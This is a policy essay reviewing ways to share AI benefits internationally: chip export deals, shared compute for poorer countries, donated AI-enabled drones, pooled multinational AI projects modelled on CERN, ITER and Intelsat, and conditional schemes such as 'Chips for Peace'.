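### Chips for the Gulf

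Permission to buy advanced chips can be very valuable. In the largest recent deal for which it has published numbers, the U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

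Two-thirds of the chips will therefore be in Qatar but managed by an American company, which decides who can use them. Qatar gets the buildings, some jobs and fast connections to the machines. Only QAI's third gives the country something close to its own development resources, and even that comes with conditions. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance with the deal's rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks. The department describes these rules as similar to the terms of its earlier deals in the region. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

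It is unclear from the public announcement how strict the conditions are. The "remote access" rules could be a list of banned customers or a requirement to record every job. Recording every job would give American officials far more information about Qatar's use of AI. The export figure is stated as "up to", so it is a ceiling and not a promise to deliver. Qatar can afford the chips, and the announcement links the deal to a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion that includes investment in the United States, an offer a low-income country could not match.

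### Shared computing for poorer countries

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites a 2024 estimate from the United Nations Development Programme that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. Public schemes such as the US National AI Research Resource and the European Union's EuroHPC supercomputers provide researchers with computing time. Dennis and colleagues find that most of these schemes serve high-income countries and may widen the gap with poorer ones.

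*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends using such schemes as models for facilities with an explicit duty to serve developing countries. It names two newer efforts, the International Computation and AI Network and a scientific computing consortium called ICOMP. It also recommends that development banks and donors help pay, with clear rules on eligibility and independent review of applications. The paper further recommends making workloads portable, so that researchers can move their work to another provider. This would reduce the damage if a sender withdrew.

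India has gone further than most developing countries, with 38,000 graphics processing units in its public AI programme. At a session of the February 2026 AI summit in India, speakers discussed a proposed platform called Maitri for sharing computing across borders. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* reports that one speaker, Sean Seow, named long-distance delays and laws requiring data to stay in the country as obstacles.

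Data laws are a bigger obstacle to using chips abroad than signal delay, because they can stop a project altogether. If Kenyan law requires patient records to stay in Kenya, a hospital cannot use them on chips in India, however cheap the computing time is. It could still train a model on public text using Indian chips, then make the final adjustments with patient records on a small machine in Kenya. A signal through fibre from Nairobi to Mumbai and back needs at least 45 milliseconds, which makes no difference to a three-week training run and little to someone waiting for a chatbot.

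Sharing can also make better use of scarce chips. If ten universities each need 100 chips for a tenth of the year and buy them separately, they will need 1,000 chips, which will sit idle 90% of the time. With perfect scheduling, they could share 100. In practice, demand would peak around conference deadlines and term dates, so they would need more, but even 300 chips would save most of the cost. Seow also saw a case for combining demand to negotiate lower prices. Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar argument for pooling resources among developing countries, which could be done through jointly owned facilities, among other ways.

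WATHI's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2025), a policy brief connected with South Africa's G20 presidency, recommends common methods for valuing data, computing power and experts' time. Suppose Kenya provides 10,000 hours of recorded speech, India provides computing time and Germany sends engineers. Without agreed values, the project would probably credit India and Germany, whose contributions already have market prices, and treat Kenya as a recipient of aid. Any price for the recordings would be rough, because their value depends on who else has similar ones, but Kenya could use it in bargaining.

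### Whether one resource is worth much alone

Dennis and colleagues raise the objection that a large gift of one resource may achieve little without the others. If each engineer at a Senegalese centre can keep 50 chips in use, a centre with ten engineers can use 500, and a gift of 2,000 would leave 1,500 idle. Those chips would lose value while the centre looked for 30 more engineers. Chips also need power, and even 500 H200s would draw about 0.7 megawatts, including servers and cooling.

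The objection is right about that gift, but sharing a single resource can still be useful if it is the one the recipient lacks most. If the estimate for Africa is even roughly correct, many people there have AI skills but lack computing, and a modest amount of chip time would help them a lot. A country with idle chips and no engineers would benefit from training but not from more chips.

Some of the missing resources are also free. Dennis and colleagues mention Common Crawl, which offers billions of web pages, and Cohere's Aya project, which collected data in dozens of languages that most datasets cover poorly. Anyone can download open models and adapt them with far less computing than training from scratch requires. The objection is therefore strongest for a country that wants its own leading model, and much weaker for a team that wants to adapt an open model to Wolof. *AI Systems as Digital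 Public Goods* puts the cost of training one large language model at $300 million to $400 million, so a donated rack of servers will not be enough for a country that wants to train its own.

*Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco and Adan, 2026) proposes a framework for financing computing, data and algorithms together in poorer countries. American export packages also combine several layers, but the seller assembles them and the buyer may end up with little know-how of its own. A sender that wants to support local development could start by giving existing local engineers cloud time, train more people, and increase the computing time as they finish their courses. It could ship chips once the centre uses enough computing time to make owning them cheaper than renting, which in the earlier example means the chips would be busy for almost half the year.

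## Machines that run on AI, lent or given

A country without engineers or data centres can still gain from AI if another country sends machines that do useful work. Harack and colleagues define an AI-enabled device as a physical device with an AI model embedded in it. This covers drones that steer round trees while spraying a field, robots that lay bricks, and scanners that mark possible tumours. The sending state can keep ownership of the machines and operate them in the receiving country as aid, or it can give them to that country permanently.

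Surveys of benefit sharing barely cover this option. Harack and colleagues give each of the two agreements one short paragraph, and none of the three categories that Dennis and colleagues use includes machines. Researchers have spent more than a decade on ways to check AI-enabled weapons, but checking a crop sprayer poses different problems. The most useful evidence comes from arms exports and a few aid programmes.

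### One fleet, two agreements

In 2020 China gave Pakistan 12 farm drones to fight locusts. Pakistan Today's *China donates high-tech drones to help Pakistan combat locusts* reports that each could spray 10 hectares an hour and that one person could control five at once. If Zambia got 100 such drones, 20 operators could spray 1,000 hectares an hour, or 3,000 two-hectare farms in a six-hour day.

| | The sender operates the drones | The sender gives them away |
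|---|---|---|
| Owner | The sending state or its contractor | Zambia's agriculture ministry |
| Who controls software updates | The sender and the manufacturer | Usually still the manufacturer |
| Who answers first for an accident | The foreign operator | The ministry |
| How the benefit can end | The sender takes the drones home | The drones wear out, or the manufacturer stops updates and spare parts |
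| Most likely form of diversion | Theft from the depot | Resale, theft or transfer to the army |

If the sender operates the fleet, Zambia gets its fields sprayed without having to maintain the machines. But the sender could leave mid-season, when farmers have no time to find another way to spray.

If Zambia owns the drones, it can decide which farms come first and keep flying them after a quarrel with the sender. But its control is incomplete because the manufacturer writes the software. An update could correct a steering fault, but it could also block flights in some districts or require an online check before every take-off. The ministry could ask for the right to test each update on two drones, and to refuse it and keep using the old version. However, some updates repair security flaws, which would remain if the ministry refused them.

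Harack and colleagues do not discuss liability for either agreement. If a foreign government's staff are flying a drone when it sprays insecticide over a fish pond, the pond's owner may find it difficult to sue, because states have immunity from many claims in each other's courts. The agreement could require the sender to buy insurance that pays out in Zambia. If the ministry was flying the drone, the owner can make a claim against the ministry, but the cause may be an update that the manufacturer sent the night before. The ministry could prove this only with records of the flight and the update, so it should insist on its own copies.

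The risk of resale depends on how common the machine is. DJI Agriculture (2026), part of a Chinese drone manufacturer, reports more than 600,000 of its farm drones in over 100 countries and regions, with 3,500 service centres. A stolen drone could easily be sold and repaired. But anyone who wants one can also buy it legally, so a strict ban on passing it on would protect the sender's investment more than the sender's security. The ban would matter more for a new kind of robot that few countries can make.

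### Drones already supplied as aid

The closest existing case to the operated fleet is Zipline, an American company whose drones drop blood, vaccines and medicines at African hospitals and clinics. Igoe (2025), in *State Dept grants $150M to Zipline to triple African drone operations*, describes a grant of up to $150 million over three years for expansion in Rwanda, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. Zipline gets the first payments only when a government signs a contract to pay for continuing deliveries. Zipline (2025) puts the governments' fees at up to $400 million. If the United States and the African governments all pay the maximum, the grant will cover about 27% of the combined total.

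The head of Zipline's African business told Igoe that without the grant the company would have had to charge governments more. The grant is therefore benefit sharing, although the fees governments pay are an ordinary purchase. Zipline has continued to expand, and *Zipline inks Côte d’Ivoire deal to expand drone delivery* (Onukwue, 2026) reports an agreement to supply a third of the Ivorian population.

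In Rwanda, the government owns the medicines and the drone company Zipline manages the stock and deliveries, according to Michigan Public's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026). Zipline's country director says that onboard software determines how each drone avoids wind and reaches the hospital faster. The company now handles nearly all of Rwanda's pharmaceutical supplies, so the country would be in serious difficulty if Zipline left or sharply raised its prices. A nurse in the remote town of Ituzi gets regular vaccine deliveries by drone but still has no oxygen or ultrasound machine, and she sends many pregnant patients to a hospital two hours away.

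Gifts of machines have been much smaller. China gave Zambia's agriculture ministry five crop-protection drones in March 2025 (Xinhua, *China hands over agriculture drones to Zambia*, 2025). Together, they can spray 50 hectares an hour if they work as fast as the ones in Pakistan. That October, UNOPS, the UN agency that manages aid projects, gave Ethiopia's irrigation ministry nine surveying drones (UNOPS, 2025). Machines like these are borderline cases, because a drone that only follows a programmed route contains no AI model.

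### What each side wants to know

Before accepting the 100 drones, Zambia's ministry would want to know:

- whether the sender or manufacturer can switch them off remotely;
- whether they have radios or functions that the manual leaves out;
- what their cameras record, where the pictures go and who may use them;
- whether the next update could change any of this.

Farm data can be worth a lot of money. UNOPS says the Ethiopian drones can estimate crop yields before harvest. A grain trader who learned early that Zambia's maize harvest would be poor could buy up stocks abroad, and Zambia would then pay more for imports. One machine can also both monitor and spray. Lebanon plans to use agricultural drones from China for both jobs in its forests, according to the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais.

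The ministry's engineers could open one drone, look for unexpected parts, and record every signal it sends during a test flight. This would expose a drone that sends pictures abroad on every flight, but not a function that waits for a particular date or command. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it, or prove that two such chips are identical. Finding nothing in one drone would therefore reveal little about the other 99. Keeping the fleet off the internet and installing updates by cable would be more practical. This would block most hidden functions even if nobody had found them, though a concealed radio could still get round it.

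The sender has worries of its own:

- whether all 100 drones are still in Zambia and in the ministry's hands;
- whether anyone has copied the AI model or the design;
- whether anyone has fitted the drones to carry explosives or chemical weapons.

Anyone who has a device containing an unencrypted model may be able to copy the model. A stronger protection would tie one model to one device, so that neither would work without the other. Harack and colleagues consider this speculative, and it would also rule out software updates. It would hardly be worth doing for a spraying drone, because a thief would gain little from a model that comes with a product anyone can buy.

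Some products already have limits on military use built in. Harack and colleagues note that consumer satellite-navigation devices must shut down above certain speeds or altitudes, so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. A spraying drone could similarly be built not to take off outside registered farming districts. But if the manufacturer can redraw the districts, it can ground the whole fleet, which is what the ministry fears, so changes to the map should need the ministry's consent. A skilled mechanic could still replace the drone's controller, so the limit would work better against casual misuse than against a determined army.

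### Why the setting matters more than the machine

A mobile machine is harder to inspect than a data centre, which stays in one place and has few outside connections for inspectors to watch. The machine may be far away and out of contact, and its owner can load different software as soon as an inspector leaves. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. An inspector would have to establish that a model follows the rules, that the same model is inside the machine, and that it is still there months later.

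Secrecy makes these checks much harder. Almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defend against it, and a record of its flights would reveal how an army operates. A state may therefore refuse inspection even if it is keeping its promises. For this reason, Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

Little of this applies to Zambia's drones. The manufacturer already sells the design around the world, and the ministry has little need to hide which maize fields it sprayed. It could bring all 100 drones to a depot once a month, where an inspector could read every serial number in a day and reinstall the agreed software. A bricklaying robot would be even easier to check, because it stays on a fenced building site.

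The drones could also help to prove where they had been. Harack and colleagues discuss a proposal, made for weapons, to use cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from a file that no longer match if anyone alters the file. Each evening a drone would send the sender a code for that day's flight log, while the ministry kept the log itself. Over a 60-day season the fleet would produce 6,000 daily logs. The sender could ask to see 50 chosen at random and check them against their codes, which would reveal whether the ministry had rewritten any of them. The sender would also question any missing code. The method would not catch a drone that recorded a false position.

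These advantages depend on peace and a cooperative ministry. If fighting reached the farming districts, the drones could disappear, inspectors could not visit, and flight logs would become military secrets.

### What arms exports show

Limits on re-exporting weapons show how well it might work to ban recipients from passing machines on. Countries that receive American arms promise to use them only for agreed purposes, keep them secure, and not transfer them without permission. American officials then check whether recipients keep these promises, which is called end-use monitoring. They check most equipment occasionally, in the course of other work, but for the most sensitive items they inspect storage sites and check serial numbers every year.

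GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found serious weaknesses in this system. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and could not show that it had decided whether most of the other incidents needed reporting. In one case an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, and the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated the case.

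These figures do not show what share of weapons went astray, because some of the 158 incidents may have been harmless and other incidents surely went unnoticed. Serial-number checks can reveal a loss, as they did with some night-vision devices, but GAO had already found in 2022 that the monitoring was not designed to detect the use of weapons for forbidden purposes. The Intercept (2025) reports that tracking in Ukraine improved markedly, even during a war, after the United States expanded its checks and added staff.

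Enforcement looks weaker than detection. GAO selected 12 incidents, each involving a different country, and found that American officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation. A sender that values the relationship or the sale has reasons not to investigate thoroughly, and an aid agency that wants to present its drone programme as a success may have similar reasons. An agreement on drones should therefore fund regular inspections from the start and name someone other than the donor to judge the results.

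### A robot with its model somewhere else

Some machines rely on a model in a distant data centre. A construction robot, for example, might send pictures of a wall to a server abroad and receive instructions on where to put the next brick. Harack and colleagues' definition of an AI-enabled device excludes such a robot because the model is not embedded in it. The arrangement is closer to API access.

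In practice, the sender's control depends on what the robot can still do when disconnected from the network. If it stops working, the sender can end the benefit within hours, whoever owns the robot. The receiver then needs the same assurances about continuity and data as any other API customer. The sender also faces less risk from theft, since the robot contains no valuable model and a thief cannot use it once the sender closes its account.

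Many machines will fall between the two types because of signal delay. A drone flying at five metres a second travels a metre while it waits 200 milliseconds for a remote model's response, which is too far if there is a power line ahead. It needs a model on board to avoid obstacles, but a remote model could identify crop diseases. Without a connection, the drone would still spray safely but could no longer identify which plants were sick.

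An agreement should therefore list the machine's main functions and where each one runs. A rule that covered only models running on the machine itself would also be easy to evade. Harack and colleagues point out that a remote automated system could send the commands that a device's own AI is not allowed to give.

### How these machines differ from phones and computers

Dennis and colleagues class phones and computers as basic infrastructure. These devices let people use any kind of AI, whereas a spraying drone or a bricklaying robot does a particular job itself, without the farmer or homeowner having to use a chatbot.

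The clearest way to separate the AI's contribution from the machine's is to imagine the machine without its AI. A phone would still make calls and send payments. A scanner would still produce images, but a doctor would have to examine them without help. If the 100 drones could not steer themselves, each would need its own pilot. The fleet would then need 100 people instead of 20, so the AI's contribution is the work of 80 people.

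## Projects that states build together

States can hand chips, models or machines to a common institution that uses them for all its members, rather than sending them to one another. Harack and colleagues call this pooling, and the common institution distinguishes it from other forms of cooperation. Canada and Japan would be pooling if they each bought 1,000 chips and put all 2,000 under a joint institute with its own director and budget. If they only agreed to study different diseases, they would not be pooling, because each would still decide what its own chips do.

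Suppose Canada, Japan and Kenya set up an institute to train a model that recognises tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Canada pays €50 million a year, Japan supplies 1,000 chips, and Kenya provides 20 radiologists and a million anonymised X-rays. Japan can no longer move its chips to another job whenever it likes. Harack and colleagues see this as one reason to pool resources, because a contribution that is hard to take back shows the other members that a state is committed to the project.

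### Four purposes for a pool

Harack and colleagues describe four kinds of pooling, which differ in the institution's purpose. In one, states pool resources for a shared goal such as sustainable development, as in the tuberculosis example. If that institute fails, its members lose some money and Kenya's hospitals keep reading X-rays as before.

States can also build defensive AI together, to protect people from AI that someone has misused or lost control of. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a joint project's models could repair security flaws in critical infrastructure or detect disinformation campaigns. But a model that can find flaws in a power station's software can be used to attack the station as well as to repair the software. Harack and colleagues therefore want members to be able to check the institution's staff, data centres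 and model training.

A more ambitious project would aim to build transformative AI, which could change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The project would be one of the largest AI projects in the world, and its members would have to agree on how to use a technology that might affect everyone.

Finally, states could agree that only one joint project may develop AI powerful enough to put all of humanity at risk. They would do this to avoid a costly race and to keep such systems under political control. Every member would have to contribute to the project and prevent anyone on its territory from building a rival.

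### What members put in and what they get back

Each contribution to the tuberculosis institute is a familiar kind of transfer. Canada sends cash, Japan sends chips, and Kenya sends data and people. The results are familiar too. Hospitals can use the model through an API or on their own machines, engineers go home with new skills, and the members may divide the income from selling the model elsewhere. Pooling adds a stage between the contributions and the results, when the members decide together what to make and who gets it.

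Pooling also makes some benefits cheaper. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people will use it. If a model costs €90 million to train, three countries can pay €30 million each and all have the whole model. Each country would still need chips to run its copy.

States can contribute to a project without sharing in its results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Britain and Canada provided research and some of their scientists, but they had no part in the decisions and no access to the bomb after the war.

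This was not benefit sharing under the definition that Dennis and colleagues use, because it did not widen Britain's or Canada's access to what the project made. Any gain the two countries got from an earlier end to the war would also have gone to an ally that had contributed nothing. Pooling therefore shares benefits only if members get something back. For example, if the tuberculosis institute reserved its model for Japanese hospitals, Kenya would have given Japan a million X-rays without getting access to the model.

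### How CERN and ITER divide costs and results

Many people who propose a joint AI project call it a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sets its members' contributions roughly in proportion to national income. Each member has one vote in the governing council, and the laboratory publishes its results. A member with a small economy therefore pays little but can read the same papers as Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget.

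Abecassis and colleagues recommend CERN's proportional contributions, but suggest that members' licensing rights and access could also depend on how much they contribute. Access would then be much less equal than at CERN. A member that contributed €50 million might get a twentieth as much access as one that contributed €1 billion, whereas at CERN it would get all the results. Ho and colleagues suggest that an AI safety laboratory modelled on CERN could publish findings that make AI safer, while its members own other inventions jointly or license them cheaply.

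The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, contribute mainly in kind, by delivering components that their own companies have made. The European Union bears about 45% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States bear about 9% each. All members can use the resulting intellectual property. Governments like contributing in kind because much of the money stays at home, but the parts from different countries have to fit together. In 2016 the project planned to start operating in 2025, and it now expects to start in 2034.

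Chips would be easier to combine than reactor parts because they are standard products. A bigger difference is that particle physics and fusion research have little military use, so rivals can work together and share what they learn. Belfield considers advanced AI a strategic asset and thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable. CERN's rule of publishing everything would suit the tuberculosis model, but not a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

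### How Intelsat divided power

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer precedent for a technology with commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States founded it in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The members invested money and paid for the service they used. In return they got a share of the income, free access to inventions and technical data, and contracts for their companies if the companies' bids were competitive on price and quality.

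Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, and a limit on new members' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then overcome European opposition on those decisions.

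This arrangement was temporary, and the United States had accepted that members would renegotiate it. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40% of the votes. Intelsat also had to charge the same prices everywhere, so when competition forced it to lower prices in rich countries, poorer countries paid less too. But this pricing rule was one reason rich members stopped supporting the system, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

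### Four designs for AI

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Abecassis and colleagues propose that these countries form a partnership to build models close to the frontier. Public AI (2025) presents a similar idea, an international laboratory run by governments and companies, as an "Airbus for AI".

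Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would have the broader purpose of buying or developing advanced systems and distributing them, including to countries that companies serve badly. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and Western companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

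| | Abecassis and colleagues | Ho and colleagues | Belfield | Forethought's Intelsat plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Money, computing, data or people | Money from members and aid programmes, with technology from companies | Money, chips, talent and energy | Investment in exchange for shares |
| Votes | Left to the founders, with managers free to run daily work | Left open | None for allies, whom the United States consults | In proportion to shares, with 52% for the United States |
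| Security | As little foreign-owned computing as possible | Strict limits on moving weights, and perhaps on membership | Data centres in the United States, under its security agencies | Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights and can shut down the data centres |
| Distribution | Guaranteed access and licences for members | Fair prices, training and infrastructure for underserved countries | API access or licensed copies of the weights for members | Income for shareholders, and cheap API access and some shares for cooperating non-members |

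Belfield's plan gives allies the least formal power. He doubts that the United States would accept a system that let others outvote it, so allies could only raise concerns or leave. Leaving would be a serious threat from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are all essential to the supply of advanced chips. Belfield compares the plan to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners belong to tiers that reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access.

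Under the Intelsat plan, the United States could settle most questions alone, because they need only a simple majority of votes, which it would hold. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree, and any four founders could block a release. Forethought limits the other members' influence to a few decisions so that the United States might accept the plan and the project could still act quickly.

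In Belfield's plan, users in member countries could reach the finished model through a central API, or the project could send the weights to licensed organisations, which would adapt the model and serve their own countries. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends fuel to power stations under international supervision. The comparison is imperfect because a power station uses up its fuel, while an organisation with the weights can copy them.

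### Joint facilities so far

Most existing joint facilities are shared supercomputers. Through EuroHPC, the European Union and participating states buy machines together and divide the computing time. Abecassis and colleagues list Jupiter in Germany, which had 24,000 graphics processing units in operation by November 2025, and Alice Recoque in France, which was due in 2026. Researchers and companies mostly use these machines for their own projects, so the owners have pooled hardware without agreeing to build a common model.

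The EU also plans five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips by 2027, or at least half a million in total. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's commitments to its AI facilities at more than €20 billion. They estimate that in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1.08 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 combined. Many of the new chips would have to come from American companies, so a partnership meant to reduce dependence on the United States would still need US export licences.

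States could also link computers that stay in different countries. A collaboration between the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol lets separate centres train a model together while each keeps its own data. This avoids a dispute over who hosts the machines, but it may be slow. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small language model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way.

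The United States has its own partnership on the AI supply chain, called Pax Silica. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports on new initiatives to expand it. Cooperation on supply chains could lead to a joint project like Belfield's, but it counts as pooling only if the members put money or chips under a common institution.

### Why members can check a joint project today

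Harack and colleagues think pooling is highly verifiable with existing methods. They are more cautious about transfers of chips and knowledge because of the risk of misuse. If Japan ships chips to Kenya, it has to find out what happens to them inside another state, whereas in a joint institute it can appoint a director, send engineers and read the auditors' reports. If 200 of the institute's 1,000 chips were moved to another job, the X-ray work would lose a fifth of its capacity, and engineers from all three countries could see that in the logs.

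International institutions have long worked this way, usually on less sensitive matters. Harack and colleagues mention an exception, the European Coal and Steel Community. In the 1950s it put the coal and steel industries of six countries under common rules, a few years after some of those countries had used coal and steel to fight one another. Members of a joint AI project would still need the usual checks on contributed chips in transit to the institution.

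But Harack and colleagues illustrate this rating with the easiest case, a project for a shared international goal. Members of a project to build transformative AI would also want proof of which models it was training and that it was following the agreed rules. States cannot yet verify compliance with such rules in ordinary data centres. Joint control would help, because members could install monitoring equipment without asking a foreign government to open its own laboratories.

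Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that both sides monitor and guard, preferably in a country allied to neither. In normal operation, nothing could enter or leave unless both sides agreed. States could start building one now, although some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. Each side might insist on being able to erase the machines' memory in an emergency, which would let either side stop the project.

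Openness also becomes harder as the work becomes more sensitive. The tuberculosis institute could show every member its code, data and accounts. A project to build transformative AI would have to keep some of these secret even from most of its own staff, because any engineer might pass them to an outsider. Its members would then have less access to the project's internal workings, and that access is the main reason pooling is easy to verify.

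### Why an exclusive project is different

An exclusive project needs all these checks, and its members also have to prove that nobody is building a rival outside it. Suppose the members own a million advanced chips and put 400,000 into the project. Inspectors could account for every chip in the project, but the other 600,000 would still be running chatbots, weather forecasts and scientific models in hundreds of data centres. If someone secretly used 30,000 of those (3% of the members' total) for 90 days, at the speed assumed earlier for the H200, the chips would perform about 9 × 10^25 operations. That is more than four times the estimate for training GPT-4.

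Those 30,000 chips might be spread across several sites, and better training methods could reduce the number needed. The members would therefore have to verify limits on training across all their data centres, which is not yet possible, and find a way to detect secret projects in countries that had not joined.

Pooling chips in a joint data centre can reduce the work of verification. Those chips are no longer available for a secret national project, so each transfer leaves fewer to monitor. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move chips into neutral territory gradually and at the same pace. A state that broke the agreement would then risk losing the chips it had moved.

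Belfield would make the project dominant without banning its competitors. Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to no one else. Other companies could buy each generation after the project had finished with it. This is easier to check, because only a few companies make advanced chips and inspectors could compare their production with deliveries. But it would not stop a developer from combining many older chips, or a country outside the partnership from making its own.

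Intelsat also began with a rule against competing regional systems. The Soviet Union launched a rival in 1971, Intersputnik, but it stayed small. From 1973, Intelsat had a procedure for members that wanted separate systems, yet it kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade. Its members never had to search for hidden competitors, because a satellite network for public use cannot be kept secret. An AI training run is harder to detect because it can look much like any other work in a data centre.

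### Cost, delay, leaks and power

The simplest objection is that a joint project would cost too much. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion and a leading training run $6.6 billion. The EU's €20 billion would pay for roughly one such cluster, with little left for engineers, and competitors would soon build a better one. These projections are uncertain. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, which would probably be too expensive for any group that did not include the United States.

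Abecassis and colleagues reply that a joint project doesn't need to match the leaders' spending. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral built models fairly close to the best with much less money, and even a project that fell short would leave its members with trained people and better infrastructure. But a model that is nearly as good as the best would compete with open models that are only months behind. Abecassis and colleagues warn that leading states may stop companies from publishing more powerful models. That risk gives a defence ministry a good reason to want a joint project, but it matters less to a hospital that can already do its work with an open model.

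Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for fusion, since a model that arrives nine years late would have little value. Joint projects can move fast, however. Intelsat launched its first satellite a year after its founding agreements and covered every continent by 1969. This was partly because the founding group was small and postponed the hardest questions, and partly because the United States already had the technology and had ordered the first satellite. Allies accepted American control in exchange for this speed. A partnership of equals, such as the one Abecassis and colleagues propose, would have to create both the institution and the technology.

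A project with more members also has more people who could leak its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, gave the Soviet Union secrets from the Manhattan Project. But Belfield notes that American citizens spied on it too, and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. AI companies may be less secure than a joint project. According to Belfield, none had security in 2024 that was likely to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a capable state.

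Belfield expects strict security to involve intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms, which would make it harder to recruit the international talent that is one of the main attractions of a joint project. Strict security would also limit what members receive. Intelsat gave its members all its technical data, but a contributor to an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that an AI project could share only some information and give each founder an encrypted part of the weights. This would give members a say over the model but teach them much less about how to build one.

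The last objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Belfield acknowledges that his plan could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one, with less variety and more bureaucracy. He replies that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies, and that several governments together are less likely to misuse it than a single government or company. The second argument is stronger if the allies can block a decision, but Belfield's plan would not let them do so.

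Forethought's safeguards go further. The United States could not decrypt the weights without the agreement of five other founders, and any founder could shut down the data centres. But the safeguards would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a model has to be decrypted before people can use it. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, so once the founders had approved a model for everyday use, American authorities might be able to seize a working copy before any founder shut the data centres down.

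Most countries would have no part in these decisions. Forethought itself calls the group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but accepts this in order to have a plan the United States might join. The plan would reserve 10% of the shares for countries that stop training frontier models, with half divided equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified and the project paid out €100 billion in a year, Ghana would receive about €47 million. Ghana would not have a seat on the board, because seats are only for countries that provide more than 1% of the investment.

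## Benefits offered in exchange for restraint

Under Forethought's plan, Ghana might receive €47 million on the condition that it does not train frontier models. This is conditional sharing, in which the receiver gets a benefit only while it keeps stated commitments, such as following safety rules, withholding dangerous technology from others, or stopping some kinds of AI development. Ghana would give up little because it has no frontier programme, but France or South Korea would give up much more.

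A leading state could offer benefits to bring other countries into a coalition with common safety rules, compensating them for the burden of regulating. It could also offer benefits to protect its lead, so that its developers have time to test a model without a rival overtaking them. For example, the United States might give a rival country AI that is useful mainly for defence, in return for a promise to stop certain research and not to steal American model weights. It might also offer Taiwan protection and money to secure the American supply of chips. Protecting a lead makes AI safer only if the leader then slows down, which it may not do.

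### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, the first author of the Windfall Clause report, proposes a coalition of this sort. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, takes the name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which led to the present system for sharing civilian nuclear technology while limiting nuclear weapons. Members of the coalition would make three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI at home, so as to prevent catastrophes;
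- to share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer members;
- to keep non-members from undermining the first two, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls give them a reason to stay. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. A central body would write the safety standards, each state would put them into its own law, and outside experts and other members would check the results. Each country would still decide how to regulate models without dangerous capabilities, so a Kenyan app that recognises crop diseases would face no new international rules.

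Receiving states could choose between cheap access to models, help adapting them, computing capacity to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these states to lead in defining the benefits, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He also warns that a state could accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. The benefits therefore have to be useful to members that stay without strengthening those that leave.

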